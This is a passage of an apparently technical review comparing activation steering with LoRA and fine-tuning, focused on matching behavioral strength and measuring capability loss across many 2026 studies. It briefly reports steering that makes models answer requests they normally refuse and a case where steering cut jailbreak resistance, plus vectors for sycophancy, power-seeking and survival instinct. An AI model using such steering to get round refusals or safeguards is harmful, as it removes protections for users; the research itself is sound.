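Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, kept the direction of the vector fixed but let its strength depend on the activation. Their method, CLAS, computes

$$h' = h + \big(c \cdot [h, 1]\big)\,d$$

Here d is the steering direction and [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 added at the end. The trained vector c maps [h, 1] to a coefficient on d. If every entry of c except the last is zero, the coefficient is constant and the method adds an ordinary fixed vector. Otherwise, the method acts like a rank-1 adapter with a constant term, where the experimenter chose the output direction in advance.

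They compared CLAS with a fixed vector, rank-1 LoRA and rank-1 ReFT on 11 tasks in four models, from 1 to 70 billion weights. In each task the model had to show a behavior that the prompt did not ask for, such as translating a sentence. Every method had 10 example replies per task. CLAS and the fixed vector also used 50 to 200 labeled prompts to find the direction, which LoRA and ReFT were not given. The table shows five of the tasks, with scores out of 100 averaged over the four models. "Original" is the model without intervention.

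| Target behavior | Original | Fixed vector | CLAS | ReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 11 | 86 | 88 | 92 | 87 |
| Overly complex vocabulary | 7 | 82 | 77 | 52 | 37 |
| Step-by-step math (GSM8K) | 24 | 42 | 76 | 79 | 77 |
| Translation from English | 18 | 43 | 65 | 88 | 87 |
| Answering requests it normally refuses | 9 | 62 | 80 | 0 | 1 |

A fixed steering vector was enough for sentiment and did better than LoRA on vocabulary, but it scored 35 points below LoRA on math and 44 points below on translation. Small differences mean little with only 50 test prompts per task and model, but the gaps on math and translation are large.

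Sinii and colleagues obtained large GSM8K gains from fixed vectors that they trained directly on thousands of problems. Hsu and colleagues instead took the direction from a classifier and searched for one coefficient to use at every layer. Their math result is evidence about that way of making a vector, and does not show that fixed vectors can't improve math.

The amount of data also changed the ranking. Averaged over all tasks and models, CLAS scored 79 with 10 example replies, compared with 69 for LoRA, 68 for ReFT and 66 for the fixed vector. With 100 examples, LoRA led with 85, followed by CLAS with 83 and ReFT with 82. With 450, CLAS led again with 84, followed by ReFT with 82 and LoRA with 81. More data should not normally make LoRA worse, so its training settings may have suited some dataset sizes better than others.

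### Do vectors only amplify what a model already has?

Several of these papers explain their results by proposing that a vector can strengthen what is already in the model, while a weight update can also add something new. This argument can easily become circular. Sinii and colleagues adopt the working assumption that vectors can only amplify existing features, then treat the vectors' success as evidence that the model already had the reasoning skills. Testing the explanation properly requires an independent check of what the model can already do, such as prompting it well or sampling many replies.

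The cases where vectors succeed mostly pass such a check. The word "To" brought out much of the same math ability without a vector. In the image study, the experimenters selected object-arrangement prompts that the original model had failed with three random seeds. The model succeeded on 14.9% of them with a fourth seed, so the ability was there but unreliable. The vectors recovered 97.7% of the reinforcement-learning gain on these prompts.

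The new faces seem to support the other half of the hypothesis, but reinforcement learning improved familiar abilities while supervised fine-tuning taught new subjects. The difference could therefore come from the training method rather than the novelty. The "City 12345" experiment by Wang and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. It used supervised training to teach the model a new code name for a city it already knew, and vectors added only at the code name still did as well as LoRA.

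The hypothesis is less useful for predicting where vectors fail. The models that Hsu and colleagues used averaged 81.5 on the translation task when told to translate, but reached only 43 with the fixed vector. Here, as in the Marie Curie result, a vector failed to bring out something the model demonstrably has. Varying the strength of the same translation vector closed more than half of the gap, so the constant strength caused at least part of the problem.

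The vector also doesn't always have to point at a relevant feature. With an input-dependent coefficient, random directions raised the score for step-by-step math by about 50 points, almost as much as the computed direction. With a fixed coefficient, random directions had almost no effect. The rest of the model evidently produces much of the behavior, and the timing of a small intervention can matter more than its direction.

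The evidence therefore fits the narrower claim that a fixed vector can produce a behavior almost as strongly as training can if the model already has the ability and roughly the same activation shift works for all relevant inputs. An adapter has an advantage when either condition fails.

Two experiments that none of these studies ran could count against even this version. In the first, an experimenter would invent biographies full of names and dates, confirm that no prompt gets the model to produce them, and train both a fixed vector and a LoRA of the same size on them. If the model answered new questions about these people as accurately with the vector as with the LoRA, then vectors could add content too. If neither method could teach the facts, the supposed advantage of weight updates would be in doubt, at least at that size. The second experiment would use supervised fine-tuning to improve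 a familiar ability in an image model. If vectors fell as far short there as they did on the invented faces, the training method would explain the shortfall better than novelty.

Partial success on the invented faces is harder to interpret. A new face is mostly a new combination of familiar features, so it may be only partly new, and a vector could come close to producing it without adding much.

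### Reporting a target that one method never reaches

Suppose an experimenter wants to compare methods at a translation score of 90 on Llama 3.1 8B. In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, LoRA reached 97 and the fixed vector reached 53. The fixed vector therefore cannot be assigned a capability cost at 90, and the results table should list it as "not reached" and give its best score. Entering the capability cost measured at 53 would wrongly suggest that steering reached 90 at that cost. Extending the curve to 90 would be no better, since a larger coefficient can weaken the behavior.

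When steering can't reach the target score, the experimenter can still compare the two methods at a lower score, say 50, by stopping the LoRA training early or scaling the adapter down. This comparison covers only mild steering, and the experimenter should report it that way. If a study instead drops every behavior for which steering misses the target, its average capability loss will apply only to the behaviors that steering can produce strongly enough.

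Dropping targets that fine-tuning misses also skews the comparison, this time in favor of fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues left the refusal task out of their main comparison of CLAS with LoRA and ReFT because neither LoRA nor ReFT learned it, though they report its scores separately. On the smallest model, LoRA leads CLAS by 62.4 to 58.3 over the remaining 10 tasks. With the refusal task included, CLAS leads by 58.9 to 56.8. Readers can't tell from either average that LoRA failed one task completely, so a study should also list how many targets each method reached.

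A report that a method failed to produce a behavior should also give the amount of data and the settings tried, because the method may succeed with more data or different settings. With 10 examples, LoRA scored 2 on the refusal task in the 70-billion-weight model. With 100 examples, it averaged 89.6 over all 11 tasks in that model. If its refusal score had still been near zero, it would have needed to average about 98 on the other ten tasks, so it had almost certainly learned the behavior by then.

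## How to match behavioral strength and measure what it costs

When steering and training can both reach a target score, the experimenter has to measure the behavior at different settings to find where each one reaches it. The settings alone can't show which intervention is stronger, because a steering coefficient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.0001 have no common unit.

### The procedure

1. Choose the behavioral measure, the target score and the capability tests before seeing any results.
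2. Divide the behavioral prompts and the capability questions into a tuning set and a held-out set.
3. On the tuning set, run each method at several strengths and record both scores. For steering, vary the coefficient. For LoRA or full fine-tuning, vary a multiplier on the weight change, the number of training steps and the learning rate.
4. Plot capability against behavior for each method. Drop any setting if another setting of the same method does at least as well on both scores and better on one. The remaining points trace the method's behavior-capability frontier.
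5. Find the two neighboring points on either side of the target score and interpolate between them.
6. Run each method at the interpolated strength on the held-out set. Check that the behavior scores still match, then compare the capability scores and give a confidence interval for the difference.

For step 5, let the two neighbors have behavior scores B₁ and B₂ and capability scores C₁ and C₂. A straight line between them gives the capability at the target B*:

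$$C^* = C_1 + \frac{B^* - B_1}{B_2 - B_1}\,(C_2 - C_1)$$

The same fraction gives the strength to try in step 6, provided the two settings differ only in one number, such as the coefficient.

Halving a trained adapter, stopping the training halfway, and lowering the learning rate can each reduce the strength of a weight change, but they produce different models. The experimenter should try several of these controls and use step 4 to pick the best, but should give steering a similar number of attempts, because a method with more attempts is more likely to do well by luck.

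*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) guards against coefficients that score well only by chance. It chooses each coefficient once, on separate calibration data, and keeps it fixed for every later test. When several coefficients score about equally well, it favors one whose neighbors also score well over an isolated peak.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an unmodified model scores 79 on GSM8K, and an experimenter tries three strengths of steering and three of LoRA:

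| Method | Strength | Behavior | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | coefficient 1 | 40 | 78 |
| Steering | coefficient 2 | 60 | 74 |
| Steering | coefficient 3 | 75 | 60 |
| LoRA | scale 0.5 | 50 | 77 |
| LoRA | scale 1 | 70 | 72 |
| LoRA | scale 1.5 | 80 | 66 |

At the middle settings, steering scores 74 on GSM8K and LoRA scores 72. This doesn't show that steering preserves capability better at equal behavioral strength, because LoRA has also changed the behavior more, to 70 instead of 60.

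If the target is 65, steering reaches it a third of the way from 60 to 75, so its GSM8K score is a third of the way from 74 to 60, or about 69.3. LoRA reaches it three-quarters of the way from 50 to 70, which gives a score of about 73.3. At equal behavioral strength, steering lowers the GSM8K score by almost 10 points and LoRA lowers it by about 6.

The size of the gap depends on the target. LoRA leads by 0.5 points at a target of 60 (74.5 against 74) and by 7.3 points at a target of 70 (72 against 64.7), so a study should report results at several targets.

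The interpolation could also be wrong. Steering loses 14 points between coefficients 2 and 3, and linear interpolation assumes that loss is even across the interval. If most of it occurs close to 3, the steered model would still score nearly 74 at a behavior score of 65, and LoRA's advantage would disappear. Step 6 therefore requires an actual run, here with a steering coefficient of about 2.33 and a LoRA scale of about 0.88.

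Sampling error also matters. If each model answered a different set of 1,000 held-out questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 4 points each way, which is as large as the gap. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question usually narrows the interval.

### Fixing the capability cost instead

The experimenter can also reverse the procedure by setting a limit on capability loss and comparing how much behavior each method achieves within it. In the invented example, a limit of 5 points means a GSM8K score of 74, where steering reaches a behavioral strength of 60 and LoRA reaches 62. With a limit of 10 points, steering reaches about 65 and LoRA reaches 75. This version suits a developer who knows how much capability loss is acceptable in a product. It also gives each method a score when one of them can't reach a given behavioral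 target.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering methods at equal coherence, as rated by a language model, instead of equal scores on a capability test. They steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For each method, they searched for coefficients that put coherence just above and just below a chosen level, then interpolated to estimate the strength of the trait at that level.

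The ranking depended on how coherent the text had to be. In Qwen2.5-7B at a coherence of 80, a fixed vector computed from differences scored 74.8 for the traits and a trained fixed vector scored 69.5. Under a stricter requirement, that the text be as coherent as it was when a prompt asked for the trait, the computed vector dropped to 34.8 and the trained one to 51.8. A study that tested only one of these coherence levels would have found a clear winner and missed the reversal.

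### How well a capability budget holds on new data

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) worked out such frontiers for Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj steered each model both up and down on seven behaviors, which makes 56 cases. The behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

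Raj used separate data to choose a setting and to test it. Raj computed the vectors from one set of examples and used a second set to choose the layer, based only on its effect on behavior. After choosing the layer, Raj measured capability on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, at coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.

For each benchmark k and coefficient α, let L_k(α) be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A coefficient fits a budget ε if even the worst of the three benchmarks stays within it:

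$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Raj chose the coefficient with the largest effect on behavior among those within budget, or zero if no other coefficient was both useful and within budget. Raj then tested this setting, unchanged, on new prompts and new benchmark questions. The setting passed if the behavioral effect was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks still met the same condition.

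| Budget | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Survived on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Across all the nonzero settings, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the tuning data and 0.124 on new data, so the behavioral effects carried over well. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behavior, but only 9 stayed within the capability limit.

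Two statistical effects probably explain part of that failure. First, Raj's rule selects the strongest coefficient that fits the limit, so some coefficients qualify only by chance on the tuning questions. Second, a 1-point limit is close to the noise in the tests. If steering changed 5% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the true loss would be zero, but the lower end of the interval would be about 1 point below zero. Raj acknowledges that such cautious bounds may partly explain the low survival rate.

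The losses on tests outside the budget are more worrying. At the 3-point settings, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 percentage points on average, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63% on average. The GSM8K figure is imprecise because Raj used the same 64 questions throughout, and only 14 of the 56 cases showed a statistically clear drop. Still, an average loss three times the budget is a strong reason not to treat three benchmarks as a measure of general capability.

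Raj did not test LoRA or fine-tuning, so the study provides only the steering side of a matched comparison. It may also somewhat understate how well CAA can do, because steering at a layer with a slightly weaker effect on behavior might have reduced capability much less.

### Matching the effect in compressed models

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, matched behavior first and then compared capability. They wanted to know whether steering costs more in quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The same coefficient may have a different effect after quantization, so they located the coefficient α* at which each version of a model reached a common target. The cost is then the difference in accuracy between the unsteered and steered model:

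$$\text{cost} = \text{cap}(0) - \text{cap}(\alpha^*)$$

Bhandari and Wade used CAA to steer three models towards a more positive or negative tone, and measured capability on 200 GSM8K questions per condition. At the target behavioral strength, steering lowered the accuracy of the original 16-bit models by an average of 2 to 5 percentage points. The drop was 1.0 point smaller in the 8-bit versions, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. They had decided in advance to treat differences within 3 points as negligible, so the 8-bit and 16-bit drops count as equivalent. In the 4-bit versions the drop was 1.7 points smaller, but the interval ran from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 points larger, so the result is inconclusive. A comparison of steering with LoRA also needs a margin set in advance, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two drops are equal.

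Their method of setting the target would suit such a comparison less well. They started with half of the largest effect they saw in the 16-bit model, and lowered it to 40% or 30% if steering reduced capability by more than 10 points there. They therefore measured the loss of 2 to 5 points at strengths they had chosen partly because the loss was small. Setting LoRA's target by the same rule, based on steering's capability loss, would exclude the strengths at which steering does the most harm.

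Each capability loss needs to be compared with the same model's score before the intervention. For example, quantizing Mistral to 4 bits cut its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. Steering then appeared to reduce accuracy less in the 4-bit model than in the original, but the 4-bit model also had less accuracy to lose.

### Why MMLU missed the damage and GSM8K didn't

Bhandari and Wade had planned to measure capability with MMLU, but switched to GSM8K after finding that MMLU scores stayed flat at every coefficient, even large ones. The scores stayed flat because the vector was added only at the last token at each step. On an MMLU question, the model picks a letter right after reading the prompt, so the vector is added only once, at one token. On GSM8K, the model writes a solution of up to 512 tokens, and the vector is added again at every token it writes. Early errors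 can also affect later steps.

As a check, they added the vector at every token of the MMLU prompts. Accuracy then fell from 0.80 to 0.36.

Where the vector is added matters when comparing steering with weight updates, because changed weights act on every token of the prompt. If an experimenter steers only at the last token and tests both methods on MMLU, the scores will reflect LoRA's full capability loss but almost none of steering's. The same effect may explain part of the gap in Raj's results, where the vector was also added only from the start of the answer and the largest known loss was on GSM8K. A fair capability test should include long answers and add the vector at the same tokens as in normal use.

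Even GSM8K scores can be misleading if the scoring program misreads the answers. Bhandari and Wade's first program missed some correct answers that ended in a bare number, and fixing it changed 1,644 scores. Steering and fine-tuning can both change how a model writes its final answer, so this kind of scoring error can be mistaken for a loss of mathematical ability.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, reports a case where both general tests missed the harm. They steered Llama 8B to refuse fewer harmless requests, and included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples to protect the model's safety. Steering with a vector taken from a linear classifier left MMLU unchanged and raised GSM8K by 2 points. But the model's safety score fell from 0.55 to 0.25 on harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. A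 study should report this drop separately because it is a change in a related behavior, not a capability cost. Two methods with equal behavior scores and equal GSM8K scores may still differ in how well they resist jailbreaks.

### When the behavior score hides a collapse

A second experiment by Bhandari and Wade shows how matching can fail. They steered four models to write longer or shorter solutions and measured the median length. At large coefficients, some models stopped producing usable text, and they recorded a length of zero.

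For three of the four models, a reply length of zero was further from normal than any real effect. The rule therefore counted the collapse to zero as the largest effect and set its targets partway towards it. At the first target, half of the largest effect, all 60 runs matched where the model was breaking down. The estimated capability loss from steering averaged 8 points where nearly all replies near the match were usable, but 53 points where at least 30% of them had failed.

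Bhandari and Wade fixed the method by excluding every coefficient at which more than 10% of replies failed. With those coefficients excluded, steering could shorten solutions by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the output became empty. No model reached even the lowest target for shorter solutions, so the experiment yielded no capability cost for shortening.

### Multiple-choice scores and free text

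Multiple-choice questions give precise scores with little effort, but a vector can raise those scores without changing the behavior. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then applied the same vectors after changing which letter stood for which answer.

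In all five new arrangements, the vectors pushed the model more towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning. The push towards the letter was 3.00 to 4.13 on a log-probability scale, compared with 4.63 in the original arrangement, while the push towards the meaning was −0.97 to 2.18. On another set of social judgments, the push followed the meaning instead, so the problem isn't universal. Shuffling the letters both when making the vector and when testing it would help detect the problem.

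Gao and colleagues also tested the published CAA vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score a lot but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made the free-text answers more sycophantic.

Raj's results were also uneven. A language model rated the replies from 0 to 4. The average sycophancy score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Steering in either direction raised the average hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. If an experimenter matched steering and LoRA on multiple-choice hallucination scores, one method might have changed how the model talks to users while the other changed only which option it picks.

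### Judges that confuse weak behavior with broken text

Scoring behavior in free text requires a judge, usually another language model, and the judge's instructions can make the match in behavioral strength invalid. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) scores the behavior as zero whenever the judge finds the text incoherent. Under that rule, a model that flatters its user incoherently gets the same score as one that doesn't flatter at all. An experimenter trying to match behavior might then raise the steering coefficient, which would make the text even less coherent. The incoherence would also be counted twice, as weaker behavior and as lost capability.

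Combined scores have the same problem. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, choose a standard strength for each method by the harmonic mean of three ratings of the reply: how clearly it expresses the target concept, how relevant it is, and how fluent. If any rating is zero, the mean is also zero. This is a sensible way to pick a usable setting, but two methods can have the same combined score and still show quite different amounts of the behavior.

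The alternative is to rate behavior and text quality separately. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) instructs its judge to classify a text's sentiment, topic and formality even if the text is repetitive or ungrammatical, and to answer "none" only when the text has no interpretable content. The paper uses a separate prompt for fluency. Xu and colleagues likewise measure preference for the target behavior separately from the usefulness of the output.

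Separate ratings still have to be accurate. Gao and colleagues compared their panel of three judges with human scores on 180 replies and found a correlation of 0.927. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested an automatic judge in *SteerCheck* that did much worse, scoring 0.562 where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference labels, so they did not base firm conclusions on it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) checks its ratings by having the judge compare pairs of replies, which ranked the coefficients in nearly the same order. But the same model judged both times, so any bias it has could affect both results.

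Before judging, Raj removed 12 of 288 sets of replies, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one reply in each never finished, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. This keeps unfinished replies from distorting the behavior ratings, but a study of capability cost should count them as failures.

### Equal averages, different spread

Two models can both average 65 out of 100 if one scores 65 on every prompt and the other scores 100 on 65% of prompts and 0 on the rest, but users would notice the difference. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that steering vectors for some concepts have the opposite of the intended effect. An average can hide such reversals if the vector works well enough on other prompts.

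Ding and colleagues report a measure of variance beside each average. When they steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards refusal, CAA and another steering method both averaged 0.77 on one measure of control, but the variance was 0.05 for CAA and 0.11 for the other method. An experimenter comparing steering with LoRA should plot the scores for individual prompts and state how many moved the wrong way. The spreads may well differ, since a LoRA adapter, unlike a fixed vector, can respond to the input.

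### Equal vector length or equal KL divergence

Some studies match the size of the intervention instead of its effect on behavior, most simply by giving every steering vector the same length. Raj did this as a control and found that random vectors as long as the CAA vectors had almost no average effect on behavior. Equal length is even less useful for comparing steering with LoRA, because steering adds a vector while LoRA changes a matrix.

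A better version matches the KL divergence, which measures how far an intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities from their original values. Luo and colleagues average it over neutral prompts and call the result κ. For a small intervention along a direction v, they show that the change in a behavior score s is approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \frac{g\cdot v}{\sqrt{v\cdot Fv}}\,\sqrt{2\kappa}$$

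Here g is the gradient of the behavior score, and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the activations. Fixing κ fixes √(2κ) but not the fraction, which depends on how well v aligns with the behavior.

The fraction can make a large difference. Luo and colleagues set κ between 0.09 and 0.11 for every direction they tried in Qwen3-14B, and all of these interventions disturbed the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The vector against sycophancy changed the behavior score by 4.23, and its reverse changed it by −3.90. About 95% of random directions changed it by less than 2.35.

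Matching on KL divergence is therefore a form of the reverse procedure, with general disturbance held fixed. It can show which method produces more behavior for a given disturbance, but not how much each method reduces capability at equal behavior. κ is a poor substitute for a capability test because a harmless change of tone also raises it.

### Unequal data and tuning

A match can also be unfair if one method was tuned more than the other. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and plotted side effects against behavior over a range of strengths, which is much more informative than one point per method. But they report LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one strength each. Their plots therefore show how steering's side effects shrink at lower coefficients, but not whether LoRA's would shrink faster if the adapter were scaled down.

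The methods also differed in how they were trained and tuned. To save computation, Yang and colleagues trained the fully fine-tuned models on only 20 concepts, while most methods covered 500. They also chose each method's standard strength on the same prompts they used for evaluation, which they acknowledge may make the results optimistic. This can benefit methods with an adjustable strength, but not LoRA at a single strength.

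The amount of data can also change the ranking, as Hsu and colleagues found. On the larger Gemma model, steering vectors computed from differences kept a relatively large share of their full effect with only a few examples, while LoRA needed more examples to approach its full effect. Steering may therefore rank higher with 10 examples and LoRA with 144, even when the two methods are matched exactly on behavior. Experimenters should give both methods the same examples, repeat the comparison at more than one dataset size, and report how many settings they tried for each method.

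## How steering damages capability as it gets stronger

Capability seldom falls evenly as the steering coefficient rises. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and rated the coherence of its replies to 313 prompts. All 313 replies passed at a strength of 1, but only 63 passed at a strength of 3 and 4 at a strength of 5.

The steering strength at which text becomes unusable also differs between models. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), Mistral 7B produced usable text at every coefficient from −2.5 to 2.5 but none at −6, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini did so across the whole range tested.

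*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) includes replies that show the breakdown. The researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to be humorous, asked it how to recycle household items, and added a humor vector on top of the prompt. They did the same with a defeatist persona and a question about a missed deadline. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 100.

| Coefficient | Humor | Coherence | Defeatism | Coherence |
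|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The prompt alone had already made the model very humorous, so the vector could add little. At a coefficient of 1, humor rose 3 points and coherence fell 33, and by 2 the reply was mostly the word "like". Defeatism had more room to increase, and a coefficient of 1 raised it 35 points while coherence fell 19. These are single replies, but on average, coherence also falls sooner and more steeply when a vector amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one.

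The KL formula of Luo, Liang and Xuan partly explains why the damage accelerates. For small interventions, doubling the coefficient doubles the behavioral effect but quadruples the KL divergence. The formula becomes inaccurate at large coefficients. Xu and colleagues attribute the damage there to activations leaving the region that training covered.

### What the later layers receive

Steering adds cv to the residual-stream activation h, so every later layer works with h + cv. Most models rescale this sum to a standard length before each layer uses it. If cv is at right angles to h and equally long, the sum is √2 times as long as h, so rescaling shrinks the original activation to about 71% of its normal size. If cv is three times as long as h and still at right angles, the original activation shrinks to about 32%. A strong vector therefore weakens everything else the activation encodes, including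 the numbers in a math problem.

Steering harms capability more in some directions than in others. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses a model's ordinary activations to estimate which directions are harmful to disturb, then searches for the least disruptive change that achieves a set amount of steering.

### How steering redirects attention

An attention head turns the current token's activation into a query, and the activation of each token it can attend to into a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

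*Don't Lose Focus* isolates the effect of steering on these scores by adding a vector r directly to the queries. The new score is

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = \frac{(q_i + c\,r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = s_{ij} + \frac{c\,r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so only differences between tokens matter. Steering changes the gap between the scores of tokens j and j′ by

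$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\; r\cdot(k_j - k_{j'})$$

Steering changes the gap between two tokens' attention scores in proportion to the steering coefficient, but attention weights depend exponentially on that gap. In one GSM8K question, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. Suppose an attention head gives the token "15" a score of 3 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. The token "15" then gets e³/(e³ + 20), or about 50%, of the attention. If steering lowers its score by 1 relative to the others, its share drops to 27%, and a reduction of 2 drops it to 12%.

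Real attention is concentrated in much the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention on ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context. The paper calls these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. A power-seeking vector at a coefficient of 4 reduced the focus tokens' share by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases and by at least 25 points in 10% of cases, where a case is one attention head at one generated token. The figures were almost the same on prompts about power, so the vector disturbed attention even on tasks unrelated to the target behavior.

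The errors fit this explanation. At a coefficient of 5, accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions fell from 75% to 53%, and 11 replies wrongly stated that the question lacked necessary information. For example, the steered model answered the pizza question by stating that the pizza's cost was not provided. Such replies account for at most half of the 22-point loss, so the model must also have made other kinds of mistakes.

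Steering the residual stream is harder to analyze because it changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs all at once. *Don't Lose Focus* proves that, within a layer, the change in the keys doesn't affect the attention weights if the same vector enters the attention step at every token, because it shifts all of a query's scores equally. This no longer holds when an experimenter steers only after the prompt, as Panickssery and colleagues did. The keys of the answer then shift while those of the question do not, which can move attention between the question and the answer.

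Experiments on the attention cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, also suggest that rerouting attention is especially harmful. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), steering the stored keys at a strength of 1 cut coherence to 27%. Steering only the values, which leaves those tokens' attention scores unchanged, improved the code that two models wrote, and every output stayed coherent. But at a strength of 3, steering the values cut coherence to 20% in one of the models, Qwen.

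### Nearly equal truthfulness at a fifth of the cost

When *Don't Lose Focus* removed the parts of a steering vector that could change attention on ordinary tasks, capability recovered but most of the steering effect disappeared. Steering through queries works by redirecting attention, so a useful method has to block only some of these changes.

SKOP blocks the shift from focus tokens to the tail. For each head, it collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and the keys of tail tokens in 4,000 ordinary examples. It finds the main directions along which these keys differ, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts the matching part of the steering vector:

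$$\tilde{r} = r - UU^\top r$$

It does this only in the 20% of heads where the original vector would disturb the gap most. Attention can still move among the focus tokens, which may be how the vector keeps its effect on behavior.

To see what each part of the vector does, the experimenters steered only those high-risk heads at a coefficient of 4. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and capability by mean accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K.

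| Vector added | Truthfulness | Capability | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 6.0 |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 18.4 |
| Removed part, rescaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 44.7 |

The whole vector and the kept part differ by only 1 point in truthfulness, but their capability losses differ almost fivefold. The removed part, once rescaled, comes within about a point of the kept part's truthfulness but causes more than seven times the capability loss. The loss at a given behavioral strength therefore depends on which steering vector is used. If an experiment compares LoRA with only one steering vector, a better vector might reverse the result.

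A second experiment, this time steering every head, rules out the possibility that SKOP helps merely by shortening the vector. The experimenters shortened the vectors in the high-risk heads to the same lengths as SKOP's, without changing their direction. Truthfulness was almost the same with this method (64.5) as with SKOP (64.1), but capability fell by 36.5 points to 36.4, compared with a fall of 10.3 points to 62.6 with SKOP.

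Both experiments used one model, one behavior and one coefficient, and the paper's GSM8K scores come from only 100 questions. The examples used to build SKOP also included GSM8K problems, which could raise its score on that benchmark. When built from reading comprehension examples alone, SKOP still recovered about half of the capability that ordinary steering lost across four benchmarks, compared with almost 90% when built from the full mixture. The benefit therefore doesn't depend entirely on using examples similar to the test questions, although similarity may increase it.

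### Why long texts make it worse

The damage can build up as a model generates text. Each steered token leaves altered keys and values in the attention cache, and later tokens attend to these while the vector is also being added to them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes this as amplification across layers and time steps. Its method avoids the repeated additions by editing the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt.

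Steering at fewer tokens can make even a large vector tolerable. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B to spend less time rechecking its reasoning. The vector was as long as the activation, but Vitenko added it only at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens. On GSM8K the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, it wrote 31.3% fewer tokens and lost 3.05 points. On competition problems it lost 3 to 7 points, and at full strength it switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the target behavior itself, because some of the skipped checks would have caught errors.

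*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found a similar contrast in Qwen3.6-27B. Uniform steering made activations diverge more as the coefficient increased, while two more targeted variants kept the divergence fairly constant.

Steering can also do more damage on long prompts. *Don't Lose Focus* steered Llama 3.1 8B to put its replies in quotation marks while it searched a text for a hidden fact. With about 1,000 tokens of text, retrieval was 99.5% with ordinary query steering and 100% without steering. With 16,000 tokens, retrieval fell to 72.6% with steering and 97.8% without. The share of steered replies in quotation marks also fell, from 88.5% to 36.4%. Two methods that match on short prompts may therefore differ on long ones, in behavioral strength or in capability loss.

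### Why MMLU fell sharply in one study and barely moved in another

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", the tool generates examples with and without the behavior. It then finds features that differ between the two groups and sets a few of them to new values. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts.

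They tested 14 behaviors on 171 MMLU questions and told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. A language model rated behavior and coherence on five-point scales.

| Model | Method | Behavior | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
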